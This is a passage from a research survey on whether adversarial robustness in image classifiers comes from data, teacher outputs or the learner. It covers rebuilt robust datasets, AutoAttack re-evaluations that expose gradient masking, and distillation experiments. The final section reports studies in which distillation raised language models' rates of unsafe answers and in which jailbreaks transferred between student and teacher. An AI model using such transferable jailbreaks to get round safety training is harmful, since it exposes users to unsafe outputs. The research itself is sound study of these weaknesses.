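| Rebuilt from the robust network, started from images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, started from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network, started from images | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
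| Rebuilt from an ordinary network, started from noise | 45.60 | 1.50 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave a network with 58% of the robust network's accuracy at radius 0.25 and 31% at radius 0.5. Rebuilding alone does not explain this, because control images rebuilt from an ordinary network gave no robustness. Most of the control images that started from photographs still looked like those photographs, yet a network trained on them reached 87.68% clean accuracy. The faint changes were enough to teach the network the classes, but similarly small changes could undo them.

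At radius 0.5, the version that starts from noise was about 8 points more robust than the version that starts from photographs. One plausible reason is that a photograph contains robust features of the wrong class, which the descent may not erase completely. The noise version also took ten times as many steps.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained other architectures on the rebuilt images, because the images might encode the weights of the network that produced them, and got the same results. They also checked the attack at radius 0.25 by running PGD with up to 2,500 steps, then an attack with Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference loss. Accuracy never fell by more than 2 points and levelled off at 48.27% under both. The second attack matters most for what came later, because it would probably have revealed a network that only looked robust because its logits were large.

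Under attack at radius 0.25, the new network correctly classified 77.33% of the rebuilt images it was trained on, 62.49% of test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% of ordinary test images. About half of the drop in robustness therefore came from poor generalization to new images, and the other half from the difference between rebuilt images and real ones.

Rebuilding the images with a thousand descent steps each takes about as much computation as 1,000 epochs of ordinary training. By comparison, 200 epochs of adversarial training with 7-step PGD take about as much as 1,600 ordinary epochs. The noise version of the rebuilding takes ten times as many steps. Rebuilding also requires an existing robust network, so it could save computation only if several new networks were trained on the same images.

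### The same images under AutoAttack

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, repeated the experiment at the more common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 with a ResNet50 that was adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. They then trained four small convolutional networks on the rebuilt images, the simplest with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each. They also trained each architecture adversarially on the original images. Figures for the rebuilt images are averages over three random seeds.

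| Network | Rebuilt images: clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Adversarial training: 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 59.15 | 52.91 | 0.00 | 31.49 | 26.18 |
| AlexNet | 51.62 | 25.64 | 0.02 | 24.41 | 18.95 |
| VGG11 | 61.59 | 34.64 | 0.40 | 24.88 | 24.09 |
| ResNet20 | 66.29 | 7.35 | 0.00 | 39.17 | 35.35 |

Under PGD, three of the four networks looked at least as robust as their adversarially trained counterparts, and the simple CNN looked far more robust. Under AutoAttack, all four had almost no robust accuracy left, while the adversarially trained networks lost 1 to 6 points.

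When the four attacks in AutoAttack were run separately, the simple CNN's apparent robustness held against only one of them. It kept 52.18% accuracy against PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but each of the other three attacks, including the gradient-free Square Attack, reduced its accuracy to 0.03% or less. Vaishnavi and colleagues tested their feature-matching students only with cross-entropy attacks, so they could have missed a similar failure.

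Smaller radii helped little. At 4/255, the four networks' accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0.02% and 3.92%. Tsilivis and colleagues then trained the same architectures on the images that Ilyas and colleagues had published, which come from the ℓ2-robust network. These networks scored between 7% and 26% at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.25, and between 0.2% and 7% at about 0.5. The network that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on these images scored 48.20% and 21.85% at those radii under PGD.

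### Why PGD failed

Tsilivis and colleagues tracked the simple CNN as it trained on the rebuilt images, and separated the test images it classified correctly from those it got wrong. The loss and the size of the input gradient both shrank towards zero on the correct images and grew on the wrong ones. During adversarial training, the loss fell on both groups. By the end, the CNN trained on rebuilt images was extremely confident about nearly every test image, although it was wrong on about 40% of them. The adversarially trained network was, if anything, less confident than it should have been.

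Such overconfidence makes the gradient too small for PGD to use, as large logits did in defensive distillation. The smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer may be no larger than before.

The timing fits this account. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained the simple CNN on their own dataset, its accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, once the training loss had reached zero. The curves for the rebuilt images looked very similar. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its loss slightly by enlarging its logits, which raises its accuracy under PGD without making any prediction more stable.

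Their model selection probably made this worse. They chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the highest robust accuracy under PGD, which favours networks with the most gradient masking. Their near-zero results show that PGD is a poor test of robustness for networks trained on rebuilt images, but may understate how much robustness the images can provide.

### Optimising the images for robustness directly

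The dataset of their own, adv-KIP, tests whether the failure is peculiar to matching a robust network's features. It has no teacher. Tsilivis and colleagues instead used kernel regression, a method whose predictions are an explicit formula in the training data:

f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

X holds the training images and Y their labels, and K measures the similarity between images. They used a neural tangent kernel, the similarity measure for which this formula describes an infinitely wide neural network after training. Because the formula contains the training images, it is possible to differentiate the classifier's error with respect to them and improve the images by gradient descent:

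1. Choose the images to optimise, usually 40,000 for CIFAR-10.
2. Sample other images from the original training set and attack the kernel classifier on them with PGD.
3. Change X and Y to reduce the classifier's error on the attacked images.
4. Repeat until robust accuracy on held-out images stops rising.

The kernel classifier reached 60.14% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.30% under PGD at 8/255. Networks trained on the optimised images did better under PGD, with 67.03% for the simple CNN, 53.18% for VGG11 and 49.06% for AlexNet, but under AutoAttack they scored 0.00%, 0.27% and 0.89% respectively. ResNet20 failed against PGD as well, with 0.20%. On MNIST, the simple CNN scored over 97% under PGD at a radius of 0.3 but 0.00% under AutoAttack, where the adversarially trained version scored 88.77%.

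The reason is probably that step 3 rewards any change to the images that makes PGD fail, including shrinking the gradient. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the average gradient of the kernel classifier shrank as they optimised the images. Replacing the attack's loss with one that does not depend on the scale of the logits made no notable difference to the networks trained on the resulting images.

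Feature matching does not reward small gradients in this way, because the construction by Ilyas and colleagues includes no attack on the new network. These two very different objectives led to the same failure, which suggests that the common factor was at least partly how the networks trained.

### The effect of augmentation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation, which is unusual. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs on images rebuilt from an ℓ2-robust network and varied only the augmentation. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

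| Augmentation | Clean (%) | ℓ2 radius 0.5 (%) | ℓ∞ radius 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82 | 8.24 | 4.27 |
| Flips | 79.77 | 14.23 | 8.45 |
| Crops | 80.27 | 18.83 | 12.47 |
| Flips and crops | 81.79 | 19.49 | 12.37 |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51 | 20.76 | 12.76 |

Flips and crops more than doubled robust accuracy but raised clean accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the gain came from crops. Without augmentation, the ResNet-18 scored about the same as the VGG11, the best of the networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on the published images. The VGG11 had a robust accuracy of 6.94% at the ℓ2 radius and 4.65% at 4/255. The two studies therefore agree where their settings are closest, and augmentation explains much of the difference between their results.

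The gap between attacks also narrowed. With augmentation, Li and colleagues measured 14.35% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a gap of about 2 points, similar to that of an adversarially trained network. Augmentation may prevent overconfidence by giving the network slightly different images in every epoch, so that the training loss takes longer to reach zero. Training for only 50 epochs may have helped too, since Tsilivis and colleagues saw accuracy under PGD start to climb much later, but no run separates the effect of augmentation from that of short training.

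The choice of robust network also mattered. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in the main experiment, images rebuilt from an ℓ2-robust network gave 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, while images from an ℓ∞-robust network gave 14.14%. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, where the ℓ∞-robust network should have had the advantage, ordinary supervised training on its images gave 3.52%. The images may have kept more protection against ℓ2 attacks because the descent that builds them measures its steps in the ℓ2 norm, but this is a guess.

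Li and colleagues then tested whether the images make a network robust when it learns from them without labels. They used three methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. They trained a linear classifier on the features from each method and attacked the combination at 4/255. Across these three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest accuracy under attack was 0.23% for images from the ℓ∞-robust supervised network and 1.16% for images from a robust network that had itself trained by contrastive learning.

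They conclude that the extracted robust features do not make networks robust in general and that both the data and the model need attention. Their test is stricter than the original claim requires, because Ilyas and colleagues wanted the images to keep the features that predict a class label, and a network trained without labels need not rely on those features.

### Learning the images against an attack

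Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, optimise the training images for a neural network instead of a kernel. There is again no robust teacher. The search has three nested parts:

min over Xʳ of the average over i of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(Xʳ)(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ) ]

Xʳ is the set of images to learn, and θ(Xʳ) are the weights that a network reaches after ordinary training on it. The attack searches for perturbations δ of the original images xᵢ that fool this network, and the outer search changes Xʳ to make the network robust to them. Retraining the network for every change to the images would take far too long, so the method approximates θ(Xʳ) with a single gradient step from the current weights. Each round updates the network on the current images, attacks it on the original ones, and then adjusts the current images while keeping their labels fixed.

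Wu and colleagues analyse the method in a linear model close to the example above. One feature x₁ equals the label with probability p, and d weak features follow a normal distribution with mean μy and variance 1. If μ is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, the best ordinary classifier has over 99% clean accuracy, but its accuracy drops below 0.2% under an attack of 2μ or more per feature. With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.04, an attack of 0.08 is enough to cause this drop. In an optimal training set, the weak features are constants, so a classifier trained on that set uses only x₁. Its clean and robust accuracy are both at least p for any attack smaller than 1. Clean accuracy falls slightly, from over 99% to p.

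In the experiments, a ResNet-18 was trained on the original CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned on each candidate set, with flips and crops. The table gives robust accuracy on the original test set under AutoAttack, except for the two figures marked with an asterisk, which are the 2019 results under PGD for a network trained from scratch.

| Images for fine-tuning | ℓ∞ 2/255 (%) | ℓ∞ 4/255 (%) | ℓ2 0.25 (%) | ℓ2 0.5 (%) |
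|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | 0.02 | 9.85 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial examples against a robust network | 10.51 | 0.21 | 11.68 | 0.39 |
| Rebuilt images of Ilyas and colleagues | 36.36 | 14.56 | 48.20* | 21.85* |
| Adversarial examples against an ordinary network | 48.21 | 17.86 | 47.05 | 21.33 |
| Learned images | 54.74 | 26.79 | 59.52 | 27.35 |

The learned images gave the most robust network at every radius, with clean accuracy of 85% to 87%. Using only 5,000 learned images still gave 37.69% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255. Learning the full set took about two hours on one graphics card and fine-tuning took at most ten minutes, compared with more than a day for adversarial training.

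The comparison with 48.20% and 21.85% favors the 2019 images, since PGD is the weaker attack. But the whole table also reports an easier test than the one Ilyas and colleagues ran, because the network starts from weights that already classify photographs well and the method tuned the images for that kind of network. Wu and colleagues report that the images also helped networks with other starting weights and the larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, again by fine-tuning. These experiments do not show whether the learned images would make a network robust if it trained on them from scratch.

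On Tiny-ImageNet, 10-step PGD overstated the fine-tuned network's robustness. At 2/255 the network scored 25.43% under PGD and 15.71% under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 it scored 39.55% under PGD and 34.72% under AutoAttack. Unlike with adv-KIP, most of the robustness measured with PGD remained under AutoAttack.

The second and fourth rows provide comparisons for the rebuilt images. In both, the network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples with their correct labels. Examples made against an ordinary network gave more robustness at 2/255 and 4/255 than the images rebuilt from a robust one, even though making them involved no robust network. Examples made against a robust network gave almost no robustness. The linear example suggests why. An attack on its teacher lowers x₁ from 1 to 0.8 but leaves the 100 weak features unchanged, because the teacher ignores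 them. Those features still predict the label, so a student can go on using them. Something similar may explain why adversarial examples made against the robust teacher added almost nothing to the student's robustness in the 2019 augmentation test by Goldblum and colleagues.

### Whether a more robust network gives better images

If the rebuilt images carry a network's robust features, a more robust network should give better images. Lee and Lee (2022) provide a small test of this in *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*. Their method, BiaMAT, adds images from a second dataset to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adding ImageNet images raised a WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.53% to 50.78%.

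Lee and Lee rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images twice, once from the features of an ordinary adversarially trained network and once from those of a BiaMAT network. They then trained a new WideResNet-34-10 on each set without adversarial examples. Over five runs, the images from the ordinary network gave 87.49% clean accuracy and 30.79% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method, while those from the BiaMAT network gave 88.19% and 31.82%. Lee and Lee take this as evidence that BiaMAT networks learn better robust features.

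The gain of 1 point in robust accuracy is about the size of the variation between single runs (1.16 and 1.06 points), so it may be due to chance. The attack is also the weakest available, and networks trained on rebuilt images can appear robust under much stronger attacks without being so. The comparison might still give the same result under AutoAttack, but the absolute figures near 31% are not evidence of robustness.

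### How much of the 2019 result holds

Three groups have used AutoAttack to test models trained on images of this kind. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The ranges cover the four architectures tested by Tsilivis and colleagues, who used an ℓ2 radius of 0.502.

| Test | Images rebuilt from | Augmentation | ℓ2 0.5 (%) | ℓ∞ 4/255 (%) | ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsilivis and colleagues | ℓ∞-robust network | None | 0.05–4.71 | 0.02–3.92 | 0.00–0.40 |
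| Tsilivis and colleagues | ℓ2-robust network | None | 0.19–6.94 | 0.05–4.65 | 0.00–1.19 |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2-robust network | None | 8.24 | 4.27 | – |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2-robust network | Flips and crops | 19.49 | 12.37 | – |
| Wu and colleagues (fine-tuning) | ℓ2-robust network | Flips and crops | – | 14.56 | – |

Tsilivis and colleagues' statement that their findings shattered a long-standing claim is too strong for the result that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019. Ilyas and colleagues used augmentation, tested at ℓ2 radii up to 0.5, and measured 21.85% robust accuracy at 0.5. A ResNet-18 with similar training scored 19.49% at that radius under AutoAttack, about 2 points less. Together with the logit-difference attack that Ilyas and colleagues ran at radius 0.25, this suggests that their figures were roughly right for the networks they described.

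Ordinary training on the original images gives a network almost no robustness at any of these radii, so changing the images did have an effect, but a small one. The 19.49% is little more than a quarter of the 70.90% that adversarial training gave in 2019, and training on one fixed set of adversarial examples against an ordinary network gives about as much robustness as the rebuilt images. The same rebuilt images can also give 4% or 12% at 4/255, depending on whether the network trains with flips and crops. The robustness is therefore not a property of the images alone. These results support the claim that adversarial vulnerability is *also* a property of the dataset better than any claim that a suitable dataset is enough for robustness.

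The radius explains much of the remaining disagreement. In the ℓ2 norm, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can be about three and a half times as long as the largest one in the 2019 experiment. None of the tests with augmentation went up to 8/255. In the fine-tuning test on the published images, accuracy fell from 36.36% at 2/255 to 14.56% at 4/255. If it fell by the same proportion again, about 6% would be left at 8/255. At that radius, the MixACM students in the previous section reached 43.64% to 53.93% under AutoAttack. The teachers and students differ, but given the size of the gap, rebuilding the images probably loses most of the robustness that a teacher's features can pass on directly.

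## Whether robustness is held in the data, the outputs or the learned function

New networks trained on rebuilt images gained some robustness with no teacher present during training. Among students trained on a robust teacher's outputs on ordinary images, some became fairly robust and others ended up with almost no robustness. Researchers have offered three explanations for the difference, and each has different implications for clean-only distillation.

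- The data decide. Networks are fragile because their training images contain fragile patterns that predict the class. A student trained on ordinary photographs should then be fragile whichever network labels them, and changing the photographs should make it robust.
- The outputs decide. A network's answers contain information about the whole function it computes, so a student that trains on enough of them should recover that function, including its robustness.
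- The learner decides. Many functions fit the same images and answers, and the architecture, loss and training procedure select one of them. The same teacher and images could then produce a robust student or a fragile one.

### Useful features that an attacker can flip

Ilyas and colleagues gave the data explanation a precise form. For two classes with labels y = ±1, they scale every feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1, and then define:

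- A feature is ρ-useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so it agrees with the label on average.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where δ ranges over the perturbations open to the attacker.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second even at γ = 0. An attacker can reverse its average agreement with the label.

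In the linear example from earlier, x₁ and each weak feature have a usefulness of 1 after scaling. Under the attack of 0.2 per input, the usefulness of x₁ falls to 0.8 and that of each weak feature falls to −1. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness without an attack, so it does not favor x₁.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled:

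1. Take a training image and choose a wrong class for it, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same wrong class.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network assigns it to the wrong class.
3. Store the perturbed image with the wrong class as its label.
4. Train a new network on the stored images, and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

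| Training images | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

A person would see a set of cats labelled "deer", but the new network learned to recognise real deer far more often than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in ordinary images.

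Perturbations might also add faint robust features of the wrong class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment on the paper in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) tested this by training a linear model on the mislabelled images using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the wrong classes were random and 6.81% when they followed a fixed rule. Robust features therefore explain part of the 63.3%, and nonlinear ones might explain more. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted-ImageNet result.) The fixed rule gives much cleaner evidence because it consistently pairs a cat's robust features with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing on the ordinary test.

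In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their joint reply to comments on the original paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) deny claiming that the dataset is the only cause of adversarial examples. They allow that some architectures might be unable to learn the fragile features, and that overfitting and other flaws in a model can also cause adversarial examples. This position is weaker than the claim that the data determine whether a model is robust, and it allows for the possibility that a student becomes robust by training on ordinary images.

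The definitions extend to distillation if the teacher's output replaces the label y. A robust teacher classifies most training images correctly, so any fragile feature that predicts the class also predicts much of the teacher's output. But the teacher's soft labels also vary among images of the same class, and a fragile feature may not predict that variation. If it doesn't, the soft labels could make robust features more useful than fragile ones without any change to the images.

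### Labels as a record of the network that made them

Wallace (2019) argues in another *Distill* comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, that the mislabelled-image experiment is a form of distillation. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about it even if the images are unperturbed.

To show this, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy, and relabelled the training images with its predictions. He then discarded every image that the network had classified correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another version, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on these labelled pictures,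 recognised 91.04% of real digits.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the results but interpret them differently. Their own experiments worked even when the student had a different architecture from the original network, so it could not have been copying weights. They argue that the student learns to rely on the same features as the original network, which was their original hypothesis. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds. A student trained on that label learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true. They also doubt that labels can determine a deep network. Although d + 1 labelled points can be enough to recover a linear classifier with d inputs, a deep network can fit far more points than its training set contains.

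The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests, but neither tested how the students respond to perturbations, which is what matters for robustness. Wallace measured accuracy on ordinary images and did not attack the students. Labels can evidently teach a student which patterns go with which class, but the student could still respond to a perturbation differently from its teacher.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives stronger evidence on this question. He looked for perturbations that fool one network and contain nothing useful to any other. At each step his attack lowers the sum of two losses:

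L(f, x, wrong class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

Here f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten other ResNet18s trained on the same task. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten classifying the image correctly. He then repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with his own perturbations and with ordinary PGD, using the next class in the list as the wrong label for each class. Both attacks fooled f on more than 98% of images. The last two columns of the table show how a new network, trained on the perturbed images and wrong labels, classified unperturbed test images.

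| Attack that made the images | Also fools a freshly trained ResNet18 (%) | New network gives the correct class (%) | New network gives the next class in the list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new network ignored Nakkiran's perturbations and learned to label images that look like cats as "deer", the next class in the list. These labels were almost always f's own predictions on the perturbed images, so the new network was a student of f. But it disagreed with f on most unperturbed images, which lie within 8/255 of images like those it trained on. Clean-only distillation is the reverse case, where the student matches its teacher on unperturbed images and may differ from it on perturbed ones. The result is strong evidence against the idea that enough of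 a network's answers determine its function nearby, although Nakkiran chose the perturbations specifically to produce this disagreement.

Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that takes the same value on all the data, so to distinguish them, a definition must also specify what the model can learn. A robust teacher and a non-robust student with zero distillation loss would be such a pair.

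His last example has no fragile patterns. The images are entirely black or white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 images to 99.9% training accuracy fails on almost every test image at a perturbation of 0.01, because fitting the wrong labels forces its output to change steeply between similar images. The same network is robust after one epoch, before it has fitted those labels.

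True labels may have a similar effect in distillation. Where a robust teacher misclassifies a training image, the true label conflicts with the robust features, and the student has to fit it some other way. This would help explain why giving true labels 1% of the weight lowered the 2019 student's robust accuracy by 10 points. Such labels also resemble the memorised noise in Lee and Chung's analysis.

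### How much more logits give than labels

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, compared the two kinds of teacher feedback directly. They treat the teacher's outputs as correct by definition, so the teacher has no adversarial examples, and the student's are inputs near a training image where the two networks disagree. The teacher was a small, non-robust convolutional network with four layers. The experiment therefore measures how well a student copies its teacher around the images, and a student could score well while being as fragile as its teacher on the real task.

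Both students had the same four layers with about 10% more channels, and both trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. One minimised the squared distance to the teacher's logits, and the other trained on the teacher's top answer alone. The table shows how often each student still gave the teacher's answer under attack.

| Epochs | Trained on logits (%) | Trained on top answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.12 | 19.08 |
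| 100 | 30.72 | 20.81 |
| 150 | 36.72 | 22.34 |
| 200 | 48.52 | 23.42 |
| 300 | 62.77 | 25.79 |

The student trained on logits kept improving and was more than twice as close to its teacher by the end. The wrong-class logits therefore contain information about how the teacher behaves between the images, and long training helps the student use it. This agrees with the damage Seguin and colleagues caused by scrambling a robust teacher's lower logits.

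The absolute figures are less reliable. In another set of attacks, the 300-epoch student trained on logits scored 74.39% under ℓ∞ PGD but 43.48% against adversarial examples made with a separately trained network. The second attack does not use the student's weights, so it should be weaker. Unless it allowed larger perturbations, its greater success is one of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

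Yang and colleagues also prove a nonlinear relative of Phuong and Lampert's theorem. If the inputs lie in a subspace, then even with unlimited data each neuron of a two-layer teacher has a counterpart in the student that matches it only within that subspace, and the student's starting weights influence the part outside it. In the experiments, students evidently also make mistakes in directions where clean images vary, whereas the theorem would place all their weaknesses outside the subspace. Adversarial training on the perturbed images closest to the subspace gave 89.28% agreement with the teacher under the standard attack, compared with 83.60% for training on those further away. More faithful copying on clean inputs could therefore still help students.

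### What the learner selects

Li and colleagues used the approach from their tests of rebuilt images without labels, described in the previous section, to ask whether non-robust features are useful to every kind of learner. They built CIFAR-10 training sets from the features of an ordinary supervised network and of a robust one. They trained a supervised classifier, a contrastive learner, a masked-image model and a diffusion model on each set, and measured how well a linear classifier on top of each model could recognise ordinary images. To compare methods, they divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved with the original images.

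In the worst case across the four methods, the robust set kept 0.791 of the original accuracy and the non-robust set 0.307. In the supervised results of Ilyas and colleagues, the two sets look almost equally useful (0.854 and 0.823). Fragile images made from a contrastive model also transferred poorly to the other methods. A contrastive learner trained on them reached 60.02% accuracy, a supervised one only 18.71%, and the other two less. Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50.

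Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features. The evidence does not support the claim that they are not real, because these patterns predict the classes of ordinary test images, which is all the original definition requires. The experiments do show that the training objective helps determine which fragile patterns a network learns. On this view, a student trained to match outputs should learn much the same patterns as any other supervised classifier.

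Two theoretical studies analyze how ordinary training leads to this selection. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) model an image as a combination of a few patterns (about k) from a dictionary of d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the pattern strengths. They prove that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on clean images reaches almost perfect clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius slightly below 1/√k. This holds even with weight decay, unlimited data and extremely long training.

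A robust network exists for the same task. It ignores any pattern weaker than a threshold, classifies clean images almost perfectly, and resists perturbations well below 1/√k, whereas a linear classifier fails at around 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and k = 27, these scales are about 0.19 and 0.01, up to constants.

Gradient descent doesn't find the robust network because every pattern is slightly correlated with the label. Each neuron learns mostly one pattern but also picks up a trace of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. A clean image contains only a few patterns, so the traces add up to almost nothing. An attacker can add a little of every pattern at once, which makes the traces add up to a wrong answer. Adversarial training removes the traces and leaves most of each neuron's weights unchanged.

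The paper does not cover distillation, but its mechanism suggests why matching features might work better than matching outputs. A teacher's output is a sum over all the patterns, so it correlates with every one of them, as the label does, and a student trained to match it on clean images should learn dense mixtures too. Each neuron in a robust teacher responds to roughly one pattern. Because the patterns occur independently in this model, the neuron's activation is uncorrelated with the other patterns, and training a student to reproduce it should not introduce traces of them.

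Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study images divided into patches. A few patches contain a strong pattern for the class, and many contain a weak pattern that an attacker can replace with the weak pattern of another class. They prove that the clean training loss has both robust and non-robust minima, and that ordinary training reaches a non-robust one. Early in training, each pattern's weight grows at a rate proportional to the sum of the cubes of its strengths across the patches. In their simulation, one patch has a strong pattern of strength 2 and 15 patches have a weak pattern of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The weak pattern's weight therefore grows faster, and once the loss is close to zero, the strong pattern's weight stops growing.

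Adversarial training begins the same way, but once the network relies on the weak pattern, the attack cancels that pattern, and only the strong one can still lower the loss. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until roughly epoch 150. Li and Li also tracked networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and found that ordinary training mostly learned non-robust features there too.

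Their model also suggests that a teacher's soft labels would help if the strong pattern's strength varied between images and the weak pattern's did not vary with it. Only the strong pattern would then explain the variation in a robust teacher's logits, so the student would have to learn that pattern to match them. In the simulation both strengths are constant, so the teacher's logits would be nearly the same for every image of a class and would give the student no more information than a hard label. A very confident teacher's soft labels also add little to hard labels.

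### What clean-only students do

The training images alone do not determine robustness. A 2019 student distilled from a robust ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs scored 40.13% under PGD, while a student distilled from an ordinary teacher on the same photographs scored 0.0%. Similarly, two students of one robust WideResNet scored 0% and 47.38% under AutoAttack, and only the higher-scoring one also matched the teacher's channel maps. The images can still contribute to robustness, since a network trained on rebuilt images without a teacher reached 19.49% robust accuracy. All these results are consistent with the weaker claim, defended by Engstrom and colleagues, that the data are one cause among several.

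The explanation that robustness is held in the outputs fits the 40.13%, the loss of robustness after the logits were scrambled, and the harm done by true labels. It does not fit the 0.52% scored by the 2026 student of Melis and colleagues. The 2019 student had the same 50,000 training images, so the low score does not seem to come from having too few images to recover the function. The explanation also depends heavily on the 40.13%, which was measured only with PGD. Without that figure, the main evidence for it would be the students of Seguin and colleagues.

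An explanation based on the learner can accommodate all these results, partly because it predicts so little in advance. It fits the 0.52% student, the gap between feature matching and output matching, and the extra robustness that a network gained from flips and crops on the same rebuilt images. It explains much less about the successes, because both theories describe two-layer networks that learn from class labels, and neither gives a reason to expect 40% robust accuracy from a teacher's outputs. A combination of the learner and outputs explanations is more plausible, in which soft labels favour robust features to some degree and the training procedure determines how far the student follows them.

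### Language models

The evidence on clean-only transfer comes from image classifiers, and the nearest experiments on language models don't test it directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned three small models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test set, the teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. After distillation, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B-IT and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, while a small rise for Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant. This is not a clean-only test because the training prompts were harmful, and the fine-tuning may have eroded the students' existing safety training. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and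 Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used only a teacher's answers to harmless prompts and found that attacks developed on the student then worked better on the teacher. That result measures how similar the two models' weaknesses are, not whether the student became more robust.
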